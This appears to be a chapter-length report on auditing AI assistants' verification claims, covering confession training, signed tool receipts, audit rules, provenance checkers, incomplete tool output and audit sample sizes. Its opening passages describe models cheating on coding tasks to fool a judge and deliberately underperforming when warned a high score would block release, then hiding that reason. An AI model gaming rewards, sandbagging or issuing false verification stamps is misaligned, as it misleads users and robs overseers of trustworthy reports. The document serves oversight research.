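*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this result with expected rewards. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, so it earns more reward on average by cheating. In the confession, it could try to fool the judge again with a 50 percent chance of success, or it could admit to cheating and point to the line of code where it did so. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time,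 the honest confession earns more reward on average.

The argument depends on admissions being easy to prove. It's weaker when a model admits a small fault to distract from a larger one, because the judge must then search the whole answer for faults the model didn't admit. The argument suits stamps well, since the tool record shows which pages the model requested.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour and count it as a failure. In one test, however, the model confessed less clearly after training. This test gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by warning that a high score would prevent its release. In most of these cases, the model admitted to wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them.

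When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better at catching lies than careless mistakes. If an assistant mistakes a remembered fee for one it has just read, it will probably repeat the mistake in its confession. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may be honest only about what it is asked, so the prompt for a confession about stamps should cover which page the model opened, when it opened it, and which claims it compared with the page.

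OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has used it in training only on a limited scale. Confessions also don't prevent false stamps. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because punishing a model for what it admits favours both models that behave and models that misbehave and hide it. A safer use would be to delete the stamps that a model disowns in its confession before the user sees them, and leave the reward for the main answer unchanged.

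## Auditing verification claims against tool records

People outside the company that trains an assistant can't see whether the training made its verification stamps honest. A permit applicant who reads "180 euros, checked against the ministry's fee page on 10 January 2025" has only that statement and the current version of the page. Neither shows whether the figure was checked against the page that day.

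### What the text alone can prove

Mason and Anand argue that reading a verification stamp more carefully wouldn't show whether it is true. In their model, a supervisor (a user, an auditor or another AI) sees only the finished text. An honest answer and a plausible invention can have the same wording, in which case no rule that judges only the text can tell them apart.

They prove this for two situations. In the first, the model's answer depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay concluded, and the study may or may not exist. An honest model must give the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε if the study exists, and decline with probability at least 1 − ε if it doesn't. The question is the same in both cases, so the same probabilities apply, and they add up to at least 2(1 − ε). That is more than 1 whenever ε is below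 one half, so no such model exists. In the second situation, the model can look things up, but checking an invented answer takes more resources than its supervisor has. The supervisor then rewards the answer equally whether or not it happens to be true, so training can't teach the model to withhold the answer only when it is false.

These assumptions fit the fee in a verification stamp much better than the date. Anyone can check the 180 euros in a minute by opening the ministry's page, which is well within a supervisor's budget. The proof for assistants whose answers depend only on the question doesn't cover one that also reads pages. Mason and Anand extend the result to such systems as long as they output only text, but the step that adds the two probabilities no longer works. Even a reader with unlimited money couldn't establish from the text and the page that the check took place on the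 stated date, because today's page looks the same whether or not the software read it in January 2025.

Their own experiment suggests that text is a weak but useful signal. Four small open models answered 200 questions, half of which had no answer, and 75.8 percent of the responses were acceptable. A judge then checked 30 percent of the responses and withdrew the fabrications it found. Choosing which responses to check by their length raised the acceptable share to 87.6 percent, and choosing by the model's internal uncertainty raised it to 90.2 percent. Choosing at random would have given about 83 percent (75.8 + 0.3 × 24.2), so length did help. Internal uncertainty was misleading for citations, because it was lower for invented references than for real ones. A stamp is a kind of citation, so this signal may well fail for stamps too.

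### Records that the model can't write

Mason and Anand propose attaching each claim's source as structured data that others can check, since a model can make up a note in the text. They concede that a system could still return false provenance. The record becomes useful when software outside the model writes it, because a model can put a false date in a field called "checked_on" as easily as it can write a false sentence.

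*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a signed record of a model's tool use. When the model requests a search or a page, the surrounding software carries out the request and writes a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the request and of the raw result, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives. After the model answers, the software compares the answer with the receipts, which takes under 15 milliseconds.

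Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. False stamps may be harder to catch in practice, because Basu planted the errors by editing correct answers, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". A vague overstatement like "Verified end-to-end" might not contradict any single receipt.

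The receipts are also more useful to the company than to an outsider, because Basu's signatures use the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. An outside auditor would need public-key signatures like those in Content Credentials. The published format also doesn't include the result count among the signed fields, although Basu states that altering the count would invalidate the signature. An auditor would have to recount from the stored result.

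An outsider needs trustworthy records and rules for what to conclude from them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts such rules from professional auditing. Before opening any record, the auditor fixes the policy, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The authorisation server's log contains no approval for one email that was sent, which contradicts the statement if the log is complete for that period. For another email, the firm had lost that hour of the log, so the verdict is "undecidable".

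### Four checks on the permit stamp

An auditor can check a single verification stamp by asking whether the software fetched the page, whether the stated date is right, whether the stored copy supports the claim, and whether the system has since recorded evidence against the claim.

| Check | Result for the permit stamp | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The software requested the ministry's fee page and received it | Software |
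| Date | Fetched on 8 January 2025, compared on 10 January | Software, if it logs comparisons as well as fetches |
| Support | The row for this permit in the stored copy gives 180 euros | Software for a known table cell, otherwise a reader |
| Later evidence | None until 20 July 2026, when the software fetches a page with 210 euros | Software can find candidates; a reader may have to decide whether they conflict |

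Even a logged fetch needs checking, because a web server can return a login form or an error message and still report success. Under Zhao's rule, only if the log is complete for that day does a missing fetch show that the stamp is false.

Whether the date is accurate depends on the stamp's wording. If the log shows that the assistant fetched the page on 8 January, "Retrieved on 10 January" is false. "Checked on 10 January" is accurate if the log also records a comparison on that day. If the log records only the fetch, an auditor can confirm that the assistant had a copy of the page by 8 January, but cannot tell when the assistant checked the claim.

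A user who asks on 10 July 2026 receives a stamp that passes all four checks, although the fee rose to 210 euros on 1 July. By 25 July the stamp fails the check for later evidence. It is still true, but the assistant shouldn't show it without the newer figure. This check counts only evidence the system already has, which is fair to operators but also rewards those who never look again. An audit should therefore report how old the stamps are as well as how many pass.

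### Finding the right 180

Software can easily check that a number appears on a page, but this is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments and traced 211 reported results to the files behind them. Of these, 53 lacked support, but in 47 of the 53 the number did exist in the agent's files and belonged to something else, such as a different experiment. One paper's multiplier of 1.57 came from a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. A test that only looked for the number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported results.

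Their checker therefore compares the surrounding words too. It collects every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores each by the words its label shares with the text around the claim. If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set in the label, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

The checker repeats the search with ten decoy numbers that differ slightly in the last digits. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

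Of the 85 certified results, 78 (92 percent) were traceable. Certified results would make up only about 23 percent of all results, but they are a larger share of the 211 studied because the researchers deliberately oversampled them. Most uncertified results were also traceable, an estimated 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in the other, so an auditor who counted every uncertified stamp as false would be wrong more than half the time.

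Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human graders, accepted 95 percent of the traceable results and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The checker accepted 7 of the unsupported results. Among the claims that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Using both makes sense if people review the claims on which they disagree.

A fee table would be a hard case for this checker. Suppose the table lists 210.00 for a residence permit and 180.00 for renewing a work permit, with decimals because the checker skips whole numbers, and the assistant gives 180.00 as the residence permit fee. The words around the claim are "residence", "permit", "fee" and "euros", and those in the wrong row are "work", "permit", "renewal", "fee" and "euros". Three of the six different words match, so the score is 3/√(6 × 4) ≈ 0.61, far above 0.12. The table also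 contains no decoy such as 180.02, so the checker certifies the wrong fee. For official tables, software should find the right row before reading the number.

### The smallest passage that gives the same answer

Showing only the relevant part of a page saves time when a person has to judge whether the page supports a claim, but the model is unreliable at picking out that part. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models which sentences an answer came from, then asked the question again with only those sentences. This reproduced the original answer in an average of 53 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model.

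Their own method, BLIP, splits a document into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance, and in its simplest version adds blocks until the model gives the same answer as it did for the whole document. BLIP then deletes sentences for as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining passage always reproduces the answer because BLIP rejects any passage that doesn't. Across three document collections, the recommended version left about 3 to 8 percent of the text and cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as answering the question. Eight people rated the passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search.

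A passage can lead the model to repeat its answer without justifying that answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year, where the passage is a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. The method also deletes any qualification that the model did not use, such as a footnote that limits the permit fee to students, so the person checking the stamp never sees it.

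If the model can produce the figure of 180 euros from memory, it may give that answer without any page, and the passage can shrink to nothing. An auditor would want to know this, since it means the answer didn't depend on the page. The test also needs the model that gave the original answer. The developer may retire that model within eighteen months, so it is best to run the test at the time of the answer and store the passage.

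### When the tool's output is incomplete

All of these methods can fail if the tool leaves something out before the model reads its result. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found such omissions in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the assistant nor a second model that checked its answer against the tool's output could detect the missing documents.

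Jeffries calls the code that produces such text a warped formatter. To measure its effect, he wrote two versions of the output for each of 40 searches, one that left out the details and one that included them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question from each version five times, for 1,200 answers in all. The agents' rates below come from the 32 searches that Jeffries hadn't used to refine the grading. In a separate test on all 40 searches, three verifying models judged whether one version of the output supported a fixed false answer to each question.

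| What the output left out | Agents' unsupported claims, incomplete → complete output | Verifiers accepting the false answer, incomplete → complete output |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the search covered | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| How many documents matched | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

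The last row matters for links because nearly every document number in this archive was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so an assistant that confused the two produced a working link to the wrong item. Clearer labels hardly helped. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

In another test, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. When asked whether the tool output supported the answer, they accepted 96 percent. They accepted 61 percent when they were also given the missing facts, and 98 percent when they were asked whether the answer was correct but weren't given those facts. When they were given the facts and asked whether the answer was correct, they rejected all 46. An auditor therefore needs information from beyond the tool's output, and a question that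 lets the auditor use it.

These rates come from a single system and cases chosen because the tools were known to fail in them, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The complete version also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the same kind of fault appeared in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes.

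For the permit, a tool might cut off the end of a long fee page, including the footnote about students, without marking the cut. The receipt would still be genuine, and the stamp would match it. An auditor could find the error only if the tool record contained both the page as the ministry's server sent it and the part that reached the model.

### Mistakes by the auditor

The auditor's grading can also be wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Accuracy was 83 to 89 percent when the models had only the documents that contained the answer and 68 to 81 percent when they had the whole collection. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for between half and three quarters of their wrong answers, depending on the grading.

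Sánchez calls this a receipt-based audit, and defines a receipt as a pointer that a third party can verify against a stored file, whereas a citation is only a pointer that the model produced. But the accuracy scores compare answers with reference answers, not with the files each agent had opened. An answer marked wrong could mean that the agent never found the document, misread it, or gave a right answer in a form the grader didn't recognise. Tool records could at least separate the first case from the others.

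The grading itself contained errors. The program marked "$8.4M" wrong when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". One reference answer required a detail that the question didn't call for, and only the three models that happened to include it scored on that question. The drop in accuracy was statistically clear for four of the six models over all 41 questions, but for only two models after Sánchez removed two questions that conflicted with their source documents. An automatic audit of stamps could likewise treat "€180" and "180 euros" as a mismatch, so people should recheck some of its passes and failures.

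Sánchez did this for 25 answers that the program had passed and found no mistakes. With so few answers, an error rate of up to about 13 percent is still possible.

### How many stamps to check

The same reasoning gives the size of an audit. If a share *q* of all stamps is false, a random sample of *n* stamps contains no false one with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *q* gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

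*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

An auditor who finds no false stamps in a random sample of 300 can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.99 percent of all stamps are false. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no false stamps. A service that issues a million stamps a day could still be issuing almost 10,000 false ones daily.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false stamp in the sample. If the audit catches only 60 percent of them, the limit rises to about 1.7 percent. Missing records can raise it further. Suppose 280 stamps pass and 20 can't be checked because their logs are missing. The auditor can't drop those 20, because an operator hiding false stamps would delete exactly those logs. If the auditor counts all 20 as false, the limit rises to about 10 percent.

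Rare but dangerous claims need a separate sample. If one stamp in a hundred concerns a drug dose, a general sample of 300 will contain about three dose stamps, too few to judge how reliable such stamps are. The auditor should also draw the sample after the assistant has issued the stamps, so that the operator can't take extra care with those it expects the auditor to examine.

If a person needs five minutes per stamp, 300 stamps take 25 hours. The number checker could cut this to about 19 hours by certifying 69 stamps, at a coverage of 23 percent, and leaving 231 for people. It wrongly certified 7 of 53 unsupported results, so it would perhaps certify 13 percent of false stamps, which raises the limit from 0.99 to about 1.1 percent. That increase is acceptable if the checker works as well on advice as it did on research papers, which nobody has tested.

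### Pages that change or vanish

For web agents that produce no receipts, Basu proposes fetching every cited page again. This caught 78.4 percent of invented addresses. But the method treats a citation as fabricated if the page no longer exists or its content differs from the claim, so a genuine stamp from January 2025 would fail as soon as the ministry raised its fees or reorganised its website. If the page is gone and there are no other records, an auditor can't tell whether the stamp was true or false.

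The best protection is for the software to save a copy of the page when it fetches it. A hash can confirm that a copy is the right one, but it can't restore a lost page. Copies needn't take much storage, because thousands of stamps can share one saved version of the ministry's fee page.

If the operator kept no copy, a public web archive may help. Suppose it holds versions of the fee page from 3 and 20 January 2025, and both list the fee as 180 euros. The page almost certainly listed 180 euros on 8 January too, which supports the fee but not the claim that the assistant fetched the page. If the later version lists 210 euros, the archive can't show which figure the software received. The operator can't alter archived copies, but an archive may have missed the page, especially if it requires a login. If the page differs by country, the archive may have saved a different version from the one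 the assistant received.

### Who keeps the records

Tool records also reveal what users asked, and some searches, such as "residence permit after divorce", are sensitive. To carry out the four checks, an auditor needs the stamped sentence, the source's address and stored copy, the times and any later evidence, but not the user's name or the rest of the conversation. Replacing search terms with a hash, as Basu's receipts do, gives little protection, because anyone can hash a likely query and see whether it matches. Keeping records long enough to check an eighteen-month-old stamp also conflicts with deleting users' data promptly.

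The software could instead send the signed receipt to the user and keep only a hash of it. An applicant in a dispute over the fee could then show which page the assistant had fetched, and the company would hold less personal data. But auditors would have to ask users for their receipts, and the users who agreed might not be typical.

If the operator keeps the whole log itself, it could rewrite it after a complaint. Zhao would therefore link the entries by hashes and have another party hold a checkpoint, a hash of the log up to a certain moment. If the log later matches the checkpoint, nobody has altered the entries up to that moment, but the log may still be incomplete, or its entries may have been false when the operator wrote them. To check for those problems, the auditor needs a record from someone else. The ministry's web server may log each request, but the ministry has little reason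 to share those logs, and the assistant may have read the page from a search company's copy. An outside firm could run a gateway that logs every page the assistant requests, though that firm would then learn what users look up.

Mason and Anand note that all such arrangements depend on the system's owner choosing to release the records. The law may force part of the decision. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for the other, and the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. An assistant that answers general questions about permit fees may not count as high-risk, in which case the duty wouldn't apply.
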